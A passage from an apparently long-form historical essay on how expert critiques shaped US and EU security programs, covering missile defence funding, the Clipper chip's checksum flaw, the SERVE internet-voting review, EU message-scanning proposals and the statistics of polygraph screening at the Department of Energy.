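Funding is now the program's weak point. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through another reconciliation bill, which the Senate majority leader said in September was unlikely to pass. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) had already reported Guetlein's alarm about funding in August. In November the Senate's Republican-led appropriators rejected the Pentagon's approach. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) described this as a cut, although the bill would provide $9.4 billion in regular money instead, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The senators wrote that they supported the program but that one-time funding threatened its success. They also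 noted the gap between the two cost estimates and asked for an independent one, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Holmes said that week that the program had committed all its 2026 money and was not worried.

### Why the same physics led to different results

The argument that decoys and saturation could defeat missile defence was as strong in 1987 as in 1969, and the geometry of orbiting interceptors has not changed since Reagan's speech. Sentinel and the supersonic airliner differed from later missile defence mostly in who would bear the harm and when Congress had to vote. The Sentinel plan placed warheads near the homes of people who wrote to their senators, with one site half a mile from a committee chairman's house. The airliner would have exposed millions of people to noise, and its defenders had promised a profit that economists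 could check with public figures. Both programs also needed money from Congress every year for a particular product, so senators knew what a no vote would stop.

SDI gave its opponents much less to vote against than Sentinel had, because it was research spread across many laboratories and companies and threatened no suburbs. When critics objected that the technology did not work, SDI's managers could reply that they were trying to find out whether it could. They could change a design that failed, and they could change the goal when a shield for the whole population looked hopeless. The Army could not answer objections to Sentinel's sites this way, because it had already named the towns.

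Golden Dome has had two further protections against technical objections. The Pentagon kept the design so secret for more than a year that outside experts had to guess what they were criticising, and the first large payment came in one piece, outside the yearly budget that had left Safeguard and the SST open to challenge. The second protection may now be failing, because the program needs regular money and the senators who control that money want to know the price. Until the Space Force has to decide whether to buy the full constellation of orbital weapons, a poor result can still justify more research.

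## The Clipper chip and internet voting: flaws shown in working systems, 1993 to 2026

Critics of missile defence had to argue from physics and from what the Pentagon published, because nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack. Researchers can test an encryption device directly by trying to defeat it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an early-career computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, did this with the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration was promoting for private telephone calls. In 2004 four computer scientists helped to end a Pentagon internet voting system without breaking into it, which suggests that officials can be persuaded without a demonstration.

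### Key escrow

Encryption scrambles a call or message with a secret number, called a key, so that people without the key cannot understand it. That includes police with a court-approved wiretap. Under key escrow, the government keeps a copy of each device's key, which investigators with legal authority can request.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on any ordinary telephone. The government worried that criminals would use it. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative that would let wiretappers decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each.

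In April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a voluntary program to make telephone calls more private while "meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) stressed that terrorists and drug dealers could use the same encryption as honest businesses. Manufacturers had a reason to cooperate, because American law treated strong encryption as a munition. They needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, but they would be free to export Clipper products.

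### Sixteen bits

Two Clipper phones began a call by agreeing on a session key, a fresh 80-bit number for that call alone. Neither chip would decrypt anything until it had received a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held three things:

- the serial number of the sending chip (32 bits);
- the session key, which the chip had encrypted with a "unit key" of its own (80 bits);
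- a checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect tampering (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips. A police wiretapper would record the block along with the call, use the family key to read the serial number, and take that number to two federal agencies. Each agency held half of the matching unit key. Together, the two halves would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call.

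The receiving chip was the weak point because it lacked the other chip's unit key and could not check whether the block contained the real session key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) describes an attack program he wrote that generated random 128-bit blocks and tried each one on his own device until one passed. Each try took 38 milliseconds, so finding a block took about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 devices sharing the work. The person at the other end would notice nothing, and the police would record a block that looked genuine but contained gibberish.

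Forty-two minutes is too long to connect a phone call, but the delay hardly matters for email or stored files. Blaze had worked on a prototype of the Tessera card, a version of the technology for personal computers, and he expected that people could share a software patch over the internet as they did pirated software. Two users who both wanted to evade wiretaps did not need the search. The receiving chip could generate and accept its own access field, so the sender never had to transmit one.

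A 32-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, because one card working at the same speed would have needed about five years to find a block that passed. But the block had no spare room, and enlarging it would have meant redesigning much of the system. Blaze also suggested taking 16 bits from the encrypted session key, which would have left the police to find the missing bits by trial.

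The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that had issued the standard, did not dispute the flaw. NIST (1994) replied that the designers had "fully understood" such attacks from the start. The designers had wanted a 32-bit serial number so that several manufacturers could make the chips, and industry had accepted a checksum only if the whole block stayed within 128 bits. NIST said production Tessera cards would have extra protection. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a phone without the chip.

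The last answer is a reasonable response to the flaw but awkward for the program, because critics had been asking since 1993 why criminals would buy a phone the government could tap. A law against other kinds of encryption would have addressed this problem. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* reports that documents the privacy group obtained show the FBI thought Clipper-type encryption had to be compulsory, although the government was describing it as voluntary.

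Officials had a decent argument about human carelessness. *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) quotes the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman as saying that people could get around Clipper. But Hellman also pointed out that Oliver North, a clever and security-conscious White House aide, had forgotten that his deleted emails survived on backup tapes. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on the government's review team, did not think the flaw undermined the chip.

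### What ended Clipper

Markoff's story ran on the front page of the New York Times on 2 June 1994. Seven weeks later Vice President Gore (1994) wrote to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress whose district was home to many software companies, and the Los Angeles Times' *Effort to Control Computer Data Encoding Ended* (1994) reported that the standard would now apply only to telephone conversations. The timing and terms of this retreat might suggest that Blaze's attack prompted it. The administration gave up computer data, where the attack was practical, and kept telephone calls, where it was not.

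But Gore's letter opens with export policy and the interests of American software companies. Cantwell had been pressing for looser export rules, and the software makers' association BSA (1994) credited the change to her negotiations. People at the time disagreed about whether policy had changed at all. EFF (1994), a digital-rights group, called Clipper "a dead end", while Senator Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, saw no change in policy.

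Industry also had complaints that did not depend on the flaw. The cipher was secret, so nobody outside government could check it properly, and foreign customers might avoid equipment whose keys were held in Washington. Clipper also needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Only AT&T ever brought out a full product, and the *Cyphernomicon*, an activist's notes from 1994, records that corporations were not interested in buying it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* concedes that the decisive reason for dropping key escrow is unknown, but argues that it was industry's warning about the global growth of American technology companies.

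The National Research Council's 1996 report on encryption came too late to explain Gore's letter, but it mattered more to what followed because Congress had requested it and most of the committee's members had seen classified evidence. Officials therefore could not easily say that the critics lacked that evidence. The committee concluded that wide use of encryption would do more good than harm, advised looser export controls, and thought the government should try escrow on its own communications before pressing others to use it.

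The administration kept pursuing escrow for a few more years under the name "key recovery", but by the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that escrow would have failed anyway. The evidence supports him, since the program was replaced and its successors were then cancelled, mostly for commercial reasons. His demonstration took away the government's strongest selling point, that Clipper would reliably preserve wiretaps.

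The police had predicted serious trouble if strong encryption spread. Blaze notes that in the 2010 federal wiretap statistics, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept evidence from them. Those figures predate default encryption in the big messaging apps, so they do not settle the later argument.

### SERVE

The Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) was a Pentagon system meant to let Americans abroad, including soldiers and their families, register and vote over the internet. Paper ballots sent across the world often come back too late to count. The consulting firm Accenture was building SERVE for the 2004 elections, and although the Pentagon called it an experiment, it would collect real votes.

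The Pentagon office in charge had invited ten outside experts to review the system's security. Four of them, David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*, on 20 January 2004. They recommended that the Pentagon stop work on the system at once.

The main objection to internet voting concerned the voter's own computer. Suppose a sailor votes on a laptop infected with a hidden malicious program. The program switches the sailor's choice before the voting software encrypts it, so better encryption would not help. The screen still shows the right name, and the election server receives a properly encrypted vote from a real voter. Banks also have customers with infected computers, but those customers can check their statements and the bank can reverse a payment. A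 secret ballot prevents both remedies, because officials must not be able to connect a vote with a voter.

An attacker in another country could do this to thousands of voters at once, set up a fake voting site, or flood the real one until nobody could reach it. The four wrote that no redesign of SERVE would remove these dangers, because they came from ordinary personal computers and the internet itself. They also worried that a trial might seem to go well because nobody noticed an attack or bothered to attack a small trial, and that the apparent success would then justify a much larger system.

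Other members of the review group thought the risks were acceptable for a limited trial, and the Pentagon at first stood by the system. Ten days after the report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz ordered that the system not be used in the 2004 elections, saying the Pentagon could not assure the legitimacy of the votes. The department announced the decision in early February.

Few cases in this history show such a direct effect. The decision followed the report within days, and the Pentagon officially gave the same reason as the experts. There was no mass movement and no large industry on the other side. The Pentagon also had little to lose, because soldiers could go on voting by post, and it may have been wary of another public fight only four months after Congress cut off money for its Total Information Awareness program. Rubin's *Security Considerations for Remote Electronic Voting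 over the Internet* had already concluded in 2001 that the existing infrastructure was inadequate, but the Pentagon built SERVE anyway. The invitation to review a particular system shortly before an election made the objection hard to ignore.

### Internet voting since SERVE

SERVE was cancelled, but internet voting continued elsewhere. Political parties run some of their own primaries, and the blog Freedom to Tinker describes an online vote for Democrats living abroad that used a system the Michigan party had used since 2004. When a radio interviewer asked about security, an organiser joked that in Louisiana, where she grew up, the dead still vote. She had a point that a new system should be compared with existing elections, not perfect ones, but an attack on an online system could change votes in every county at once, which a dishonest clerk in one parish can't do.

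Shortly before the 2010 election, Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack the internet voting system it had built for overseas voters. Within 48 hours a University of Michigan team took control and changed the votes already cast. City staff did not notice for nearly two business days, although the team had made the site play the university's fight song. The city then let voters download blank ballots but not return them online. NIST (2011) studied remote voting for military and overseas voters, and in 2014 Congress repealed its requirement that the Pentagon run another trial. Many American states still accept some ballots from abroad by email, fax or website.

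Estonia has offered internet voting to all its voters since 2005 and has kept it despite repeated criticism from security researchers. Supporters of internet voting can reasonably say that no one has shown a stolen election there. The SERVE reviewers would answer that malicious software could change votes and leave little evidence. Estonia has reduced that risk by letting voters check on a phone that the server holds the vote they cast, though the check helps only those who use it.

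### "Keys Under Doormats"

After 2013, when companies began to encrypt phones and messages by default, the FBI and British ministers again asked for access to the encrypted data. They did not publish a design that specialists could test. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), written by fifteen specialists including Blaze and several other veterans of the Clipper dispute, instead examined what any such system would have to do.

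"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper by fifteen security experts, described several problems with guaranteeing police access to encrypted messages. Good modern systems discard each session key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep a key that opens them, and whoever stored such keys for millions of people would become a very attractive target. Thousands of apps would also need the new feature, and each addition brings mistakes. Finally, a company that opens messages for Washington will get the same request from Beijing, and no one had proposed a rule for which governments would qualify. The paper ended with a list of questions that officials should answer before anyone took the demand seriously.

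Officials usually replied that talented engineers would find a way if they tried. This answer was convenient because it included no design in which critics could find flaws, and each failure to meet the demand looked like a lack of effort. That October the Obama administration decided not to seek a law for the time being. The specialists' paper was one influence among several, and technology companies were again on the same side. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case after paying outsiders to get in. Blaze had argued in 2011 that investigators would adapt in roughly this way, by targeting a suspect's device instead of everybody's encryption.

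### Scanning private messages in Europe

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call "Chat Control", that could oblige messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. It would have covered services with end-to-end encryption, which can't read the messages on their servers because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. The search would therefore have to take place on users' phones, before encryption. Security experts and civil society groups objected the day after the proposal, in ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022).

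The proposal covered three tasks that varied widely in difficulty. Software can find copies of known images by comparing digital fingerprints, and services have used one such tool, PhotoDNA, since 2009. Finding new images, or adults grooming children in conversation, requires guessing. Technologists who signed a letter published by CDT (2023), a digital-rights group, considered the guessing far too unreliable and warned that determined offenders can evade even fingerprint matching. Because abuse material is a tiny share of what people send, even a low error rate could produce far more wrong flags than correct ones.

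Supporters answered that detection tools improve only in use. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) predicted that compulsory detection, with monitoring and public reporting, would push companies to build better tools. Most software does improve this way, but the argument holds only if early mistakes are tolerable, and here each mistake could send somebody's private photographs to the police.

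More than 300 scientists signed an open letter in July 2023, and the number later passed 450. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, published a reply, but Troncoso and Preneel (2023), two of the organisers, complained that she had answered claims they never made. By September 2025 the draft covered only images and links, but nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries still opposed it (Help Net Security, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*).

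The governments gave up compulsory scanning that autumn. Denmark, which was chairing their talks, withdrew the requirement because it could not get a majority, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025). The scientists had supplied reluctant governments with arguments for three years, but a public campaign and national politics pushed the same way, and nobody has shown which mattered most. The governments have so far narrowed the proposal. Their version, agreed in November 2025, would let companies scan voluntarily, as a temporary law already allows. That law was due to expire in April 2026, and in July the EU reinstated it until April 2028.

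Governments and the European Parliament have since been negotiating a final text. By late November 2026 they had provisionally left encrypted messages out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to particular suspects and known material, with prior approval required.

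The position on encryption then changed again. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the governments' talks. Germany's bar association warns that the proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme and so might allow scanning on users' phones after all. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a new letter that 594 researchers had signed by 1 December. They support the Parliament's limit to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, and they say that image matching has proved much less precise and secure than its promoters claimed. The governments' ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December. The last round of talks is due on 8 December, and a deal is far from certain.

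### Does a demonstration persuade more?

The Clipper chip allows a rough comparison between suggesting a flaw and demonstrating it. On 27 January 1994 Ken Shirriff pointed out on an internet discussion group that the checksum might be too short to stop guessing. Blaze, who credits Shirriff, had the same idea independently, tested it on a card the NSA had lent him, and made the front page. The experiment was not the only difference, since Blaze also had the backing of a famous laboratory and a reporter had a leaked draft. But after the experiment, officials could not deny the flaw. They argued instead that it was minor, that they had always known about it, and that the next version would fix it.

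As those answers show, a demonstration proves only that one design fails in one way, so the sponsor knows what to repair. The SERVE reviewers had not demonstrated a break-in, but they argued that no version of the system could be safe on the computers people owned, so the Pentagon could not reply with a patch. Governments can more easily dismiss such a prediction as pessimism, as they did when opponents of message scanning made one. The SERVE reviewers' prediction carried more weight in 2004 because the Pentagon had chosen them and an election was coming.

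In 2019 researchers found that insiders could have altered votes in Swiss Post's online voting system without detection, and Swiss Post withdrew it. After a redesign, three cantons began using it again in 2023.

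## Polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy, 1999 to 2026

The Pentagon was free to ignore the experts who reviewed SERVE. When the US Department of Energy began giving polygraph tests to staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, however, Congress required it by law to take account of a scientific study of the tests. The study was highly critical. The Department first proposed no changes, then cut the program to a fraction of its planned size, but it continued to test some people who were not under suspicion.

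Scientists had doubted the polygraph for decades. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research and found too little evidence to establish that the test worked for screening, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 history by the Congressional Research Service. The review also found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted during the test than about the result. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally stopped employers from using polygraphs to screen job applicants, but it exempted governments that tested their own employees and let federal agencies test many contractors in defence, intelligence and nuclear weapons work.

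A polygraph measures physical reactions and does not detect lies. Tubes around the chest and abdomen record breathing, metal plates on two fingers record sweating, and a cuff on the arm records blood pressure and heart rate. An examiner asks "relevant" questions, such as whether the person has spied against the United States, and mixes in comparison questions likely to make almost anyone a little uneasy. In theory, an honest person reacts more to the comparison questions and a spy more to the relevant ones. The Department's examination took about two and a half hours, including a long interview before the test. An examiner who saw a strong reaction to the relevant questions recorded a "significant response".

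### From 800 people to 13,000

Until 1999 the Department used polygraphs only to investigate particular events. In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen American nuclear weapons secrets, and investigators came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Prosecutors brought 59 felony counts against Lee over the handling of classified information but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count.

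The affair made the laboratories look careless. President Clinton had already told the Department, in a classified directive of February 1998, to consider polygraph screening, and in March 1999 the Department began testing about 800 people in high-risk programs. That August it proposed to test 3,000. In the autumn Congress required tests for about 13,000 people. After laboratory staff protested, the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, announced in December that testing 800 would be enough and that he would ask Congress to change the law. In 2000 Congress instead extended the requirement to people with access to especially restricted intelligence.

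The Department hoped screening would deter leaks and reveal them sooner. It also wanted to grant temporary clearances faster and give employees under suspicion a quick way to clear themselves.

Many of the people the department planned to test were physicists and engineers, who knew how to judge a measuring instrument and had a low opinion of the polygraph. An expert panel set up by the House intelligence committee visited the laboratories in 2000 and reported a "very negative" attitude, ranging from reasoned caution to anger. The panel considered the polygraph essential, but it conceded most of the scientists' complaint when it explained that they prefer precise and reliable techniques and that the polygraph is neither.

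In November 2000 the Department hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The $860,000 study began the following January, according to *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*, a page on a site that campaigns against the tests. In December 2001, before the study was finished, Congress required the Department to propose new polygraph regulations within six months of the study's publication, taking its results into account. But the same law required the Department to carry out "a new counterintelligence polygraph program", so testing was to continue whatever the study found.

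### The evidence

The National Research Council released *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* in October 2002, though the book is dated 2003. Its committee found only 57 studies good enough to measure the test's accuracy. Fifty were laboratory reports covering 3,099 examinations, in which students, military trainees and other volunteers typically lied or told the truth about a mock crime. The other seven used 582 real tests from the files of police and private examiners.

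The National Research Council summarised each study with an accuracy index, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the charts than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, so the polygraph does much better than chance when examiners ask about a specific event. But among studies that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

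The committee thought these figures were too high. In the laboratory studies, almost nobody had anything serious to lose, and the test came straight after a clear-cut event. In the field studies, examiners often knew the other evidence before they started. Researchers also often rely on confessions to establish who was lying. A guilty person who passes the test is less likely to face hard questioning and confess, so the test's misses tend to go unrecorded. Medical tests have similarly looked better in early trials than in ordinary clinics.

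Examiners argue the opposite, that real tests work better because real liars are more frightened. Two earlier reviews found higher accuracy when people had stronger motives to succeed, but the committee considered both too limited to settle the matter. A truthful person who fears a false accusation may also be frightened. The committee cited evidence that people from stigmatised groups, and people whom others already believe guilty, may show the reactions that examiners expect from liars.

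Screening is harder still, because the examiner has no specific event to ask about. "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" might refer to selling bomb designs or to making a careless remark to a spouse. Someone who has made such a remark may not know whether the truthful answer is yes or no. The committee found only one field study that bore directly on job-applicant screening, and it was flawed. Four laboratory studies, including one of the Department's own test, simulated screening and found accuracy typical of polygraph studies, but the participants who lied were still hiding one specific, recent act.

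### Ten spies among ten thousand

Suppose the Department tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was better than any real screening test could achieve. An examiner can read the same charts strictly, failing anyone whose reactions look at all doubtful, or leniently, failing only people with the most striking reactions. The committee called these the "suspicious" and "friendly" thresholds.

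| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The figures come from a simple model. Imagine that the examiner turns each set of charts into a score. Truthful people's scores form a bell curve, and liars' scores form a curve of the same shape that sits d standard deviations higher. The accuracy index A is then

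A = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An index of 0.90 puts the two curves about 1.81 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of liars, the cut-off has to sit 0.84 below the liars' average, which is only 0.97 above the truthful average, and about one truthful person in six scores higher than that. Moving the cut-off up to 2.65 spares nearly all the truthful people, but it lets 80% of the liars pass. No cut-off avoids both problems, because the curves overlap. With an index of 0.80, closer to what the committee expected in practice, a test that caught the same eight spies would fail about 3,600 loyal employees.

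Polygraph screening works poorly mainly because very few of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of all liars. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, about 81% of those the test flags will be guilty. In a workforce with one guilty person in a thousand, only about 0.4% of those flagged will be. A detective who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal cases may therefore be right about those cases but wrong to recommend it for screening.

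The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, cited 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy between 80% and 98%, and saw no reason to expect a large drop in screening. A test that was 98% accurate for both spies and loyal employees would catch nearly all ten spies and wrongly flag about 200 people, whom the Department could investigate without much trouble. But 98% was the best result from studies that mostly covered specific-event tests, and the committee had given good reasons to expect worse from screening. A spy also has time to practise. Conscious effort can alter all the reactions that the polygraph records, and in some laboratory studies liars learned to pass.

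A reliable second check on people who failed the polygraph could have made the program workable, but the committee knew of none. Without one, the Department would have had to investigate everyone who failed or disrupt the careers of hundreds of loyal specialists to stop one spy.

The Department reported very few failures, so the committee inferred that the Department's examiners were using something like the lenient threshold. Fewer innocent employees would fail under that threshold, but most spies would pass.

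### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the tests argued that screening could be useful even if it was inaccurate. They said that a person who expects a polygraph may decide not to sell secrets, or not to apply for the job, and that people confess during the interview to things investigators would never have found. If so, even a lenient test that catches almost nobody could be worth having.

The National Research Council committee accepted part of this, judging from field reports and indirect research that screening probably had some value of this kind. It also thought random tests would probably deter people better than tests on a fixed schedule. But the value comes from what people believe about the machine. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a "bogus pipeline", an inert box they believe is a polygraph. It added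 that proof that a technique is weak would eventually erode that belief.

The deterrence argument was weak, especially at Los Alamos, because the Department wanted to deter people who read technical reports for a living and already doubted the test. A trained foreign agent would have even more reason to learn its limits. An ordinary employee tempted to take documents home might still be nervous, so the tests may have deterred carelessness better than espionage, although nobody had collected the data to show that they deterred either.

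The committee thought the greater danger was that officials would believe in the polygraph too, and might relax their other checks on people who passed. Stephen Fienberg, the Carnegie Mellon statistician who chaired the committee, considered this the most serious problem with screening. He preferred measures that another expert commission had already recommended to the Department, which would make secrets harder to take and thefts easier to notice without judging anybody's honesty.

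### The Department changes its mind

When the study appeared, Jeff Bingaman, the chairman of the Senate energy committee, and his Republican colleague Pete Domenici called on the Department to abolish the tests, as Vedantam reported in *Can Polygraphs Detect Spies?* for the Washington Post. Both represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and the main Sandia laboratory.

On 14 April 2003, close to the legal deadline, the Department proposed to keep its existing polygraph program despite the scientists' concerns. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the struggle against terrorism, and argued that the program already met those concerns because the Department used a failed test only to start an investigation. Most of the comments the Department received on the proposal were critical, and some managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment.

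For a Senate hearing on 4 September 2003, Fienberg had prepared testimony attacking the April proposal, but Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told him beforehand that the Department was about to back away from it. McSlarrow told the senators that he had recommended compulsory screening only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. That would cut the number affected from potentially well over 20,000 to about 4,500. Other staff would face random tests.

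Fienberg (2003) welcomed the change and told the senators that it appeared "strongly influenced by parts of our report". But he found the proposed numbers "remarkably high", since as many as half of the laboratory employees previously covered might still face a test. He warned that a random program could in effect become mandatory screening if it tested too many people. He liked McSlarrow's suggestion that officials treat a failed test much like an anonymous tip, but pointed out that they still had no scientific way to check the tip and that a second polygraph would not be adequate.

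The formal proposal followed on 7 January 2005. It kept compulsory tests for counterintelligence staff, intelligence offices and the most secret programs, and for people with regular access to top secret material, a group that the Department put at fewer than 1,000. About 6,000 others would be eligible for random tests, and the Department would test a small percentage of them each year. The Department defended the remaining tests by saying that the committee had objected only to using polygraph results as the sole basis for deciding who could see secrets. This understated the committee's objection. The committee had concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it for employee screening, and its advice to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate applied "if polygraph screening is to be used at all".

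Ten individuals and groups sent comments, and only one supported the Department's reliance on the polygraph. Most of the others wanted it to stop the tests entirely. In its final rule, the Department of Energy (2006) replied that it could not lawfully do so, because Congress had known about the scientific controversy and had still ordered a polygraph program. The 2001 law had required at least some form of program before the scientists reported.

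### What the 2006 rule kept

The final rule took effect on 30 October 2006. It replaced compulsory polygraphs with a counterintelligence evaluation, mainly a review of the person's security file, for applicants to high-risk positions and every five years for people already in them. It left five situations in which someone would take a polygraph:

1. The evaluation of an applicant or employee turns up signs of a foreign connection, such as secret dealings with a foreign government.
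2. An employee is to join work inside the Department that involves another agency, and that agency requires the test.
3. An employee is to move to another agency, and that agency asks for the test.
4. An employee comes up in the random selection for an evaluation, which always includes a polygraph.
5. A specific incident with a possible foreign connection gives the Department reason to test someone.

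An employee with access to classified information could also ask for a test after such an incident. The rule barred officials from punishing anyone or recommending against access solely because of a polygraph result, and required them to record every examination. It did not create the independent oversight that three commenters had wanted. Anyone in a covered position who refused a required test would lose access to the protected information.

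The science best supports testing in the first and fifth situations, where investigators already have a particular reason for suspicion. The second and third are other agencies' screening programs, which Energy Department staff have to satisfy when they work with those agencies. The fourth is random screening of a broad pool that included everyone in the high-risk positions, staff with regular access to certain weapon design information, and the administrators of classified computer systems. The Congressional Research Service summarised the rule as an end to screening "without specific cause", but random screening tests people without specific cause.

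The Department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007, compared with the 20,000 or more who would have been subject to testing under the April 2003 plan. These figures overstate the cut, because the old plan would have tested each person only once every five years, or about 4,000 people a year. The number of tests a year therefore fell by half at most if the new estimate covered one year, or by around 70% if it covered two. The new estimate was also well above the 800 that Secretary Richardson had thought sufficient in 1999.

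The program counts as narrowed, and the study deserves much of the credit. Congress had named the study in the law, Fienberg attributed the September change to it, and the Department relied on it in the final rule to justify testing after specific incidents. But six months after the study was published, the Department had still proposed to keep the whole program. By September, hostile comments had accumulated and the Department faced a hearing before a committee whose two leading members had for a year wanted to end the tests. The laboratory scientists could not have narrowed the program alone either. They had persuaded Richardson in 1999, and Congress responded by expanding the testing to more people. The study gave the senators authoritative support that the staff could not, because the staff had an obvious interest in avoiding the tests.

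### The other agencies

The National Research Council wrote that its conclusions probably applied wherever spies were very rare and mistakes had very serious consequences. That describes most of the agencies that screen with polygraphs. An appendix by the Council lists the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Secret Service and several others. These agencies kept screening with polygraphs. In *Pseudoscience applied to scientists*, Brickley reported that Fienberg told The Scientist the polygraph was still in use at "every three- and four-letter agency you can imagine", including the Postal Service.

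Nobody had ordered those agencies to answer the study. They also had fewer employees who could object as effectively as weapons physicists. An applicant the CIA rejects has no laboratory director or senator to complain to, and may never learn how much the test counted. Secrecy also made the tests harder to challenge, because the CIA had long defended them with classified research that outsiders could not examine. When the committee asked federal agencies for classified work on how people beat the polygraph, it received none.

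In 2008 the Pentagon increased its polygraph screening and began hiring outside contractors to run the tests. It also planned to issue hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan, which Fienberg called a mockery of his committee's advice. The outgoing Bush administration then published a legal opinion that a forty-year-old memorandum from President Johnson limiting the use of polygraphs no longer bound federal agencies.

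More recently, officials have used the tests to look for people who talk to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI both used polygraphs in leak investigations in 2025. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 officers and civilians of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, and asked whether they had passed information to reporters. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) cites the New York Times's account that the leaks concerned the war with Iran and the munitions shortage it caused. The Joint Staff has roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people, according to *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) reported that in November the Justice Department was threatening its top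 officials with tests.

A leak hunt is a better use of the polygraph than a search for spies, because a leak has already happened and more people leak than spy. If exactly one of the 50 Joint Staff members was responsible, and the test performed as well as in the committee's strict example, it would have an 80% chance of catching the leaker and would also fail about eight innocent people. Investigators could manage nine suspects by checking telephone records and similar evidence, but treating a failed test as proof would do serious harm, because about eight of the nine would be innocent. If the leaker was never among the 50, everyone who failed would be innocent. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, was wary of the certainty that the tests can appear to convey (*The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, 2026).

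The Pentagon has also looked for a better instrument than the polygraph. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides on AI tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate whether someone is trustworthy. Lawyers, scientists and auditors of AI systems objected that such tools lack scientific support and would compound the polygraph's errors. Asked about the criticism, the agency that vets security clearances replied at the end of September that its "Modernizing Polygraph" research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of voices and facial expressions. It did not rule out using them later. It also did not mention another kind of model in the slides, which looks for deceptive patterns in spoken and written language.

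The Energy Department study's arithmetic applies to these tools as much as to the polygraph. In the committee's model, if one employee in a thousand is a spy, a test that catches 80% of spies needs an accuracy index of about 0.998 for half the people it flags to be spies.

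## Total Information Awareness and its successors, 2002 to 2026

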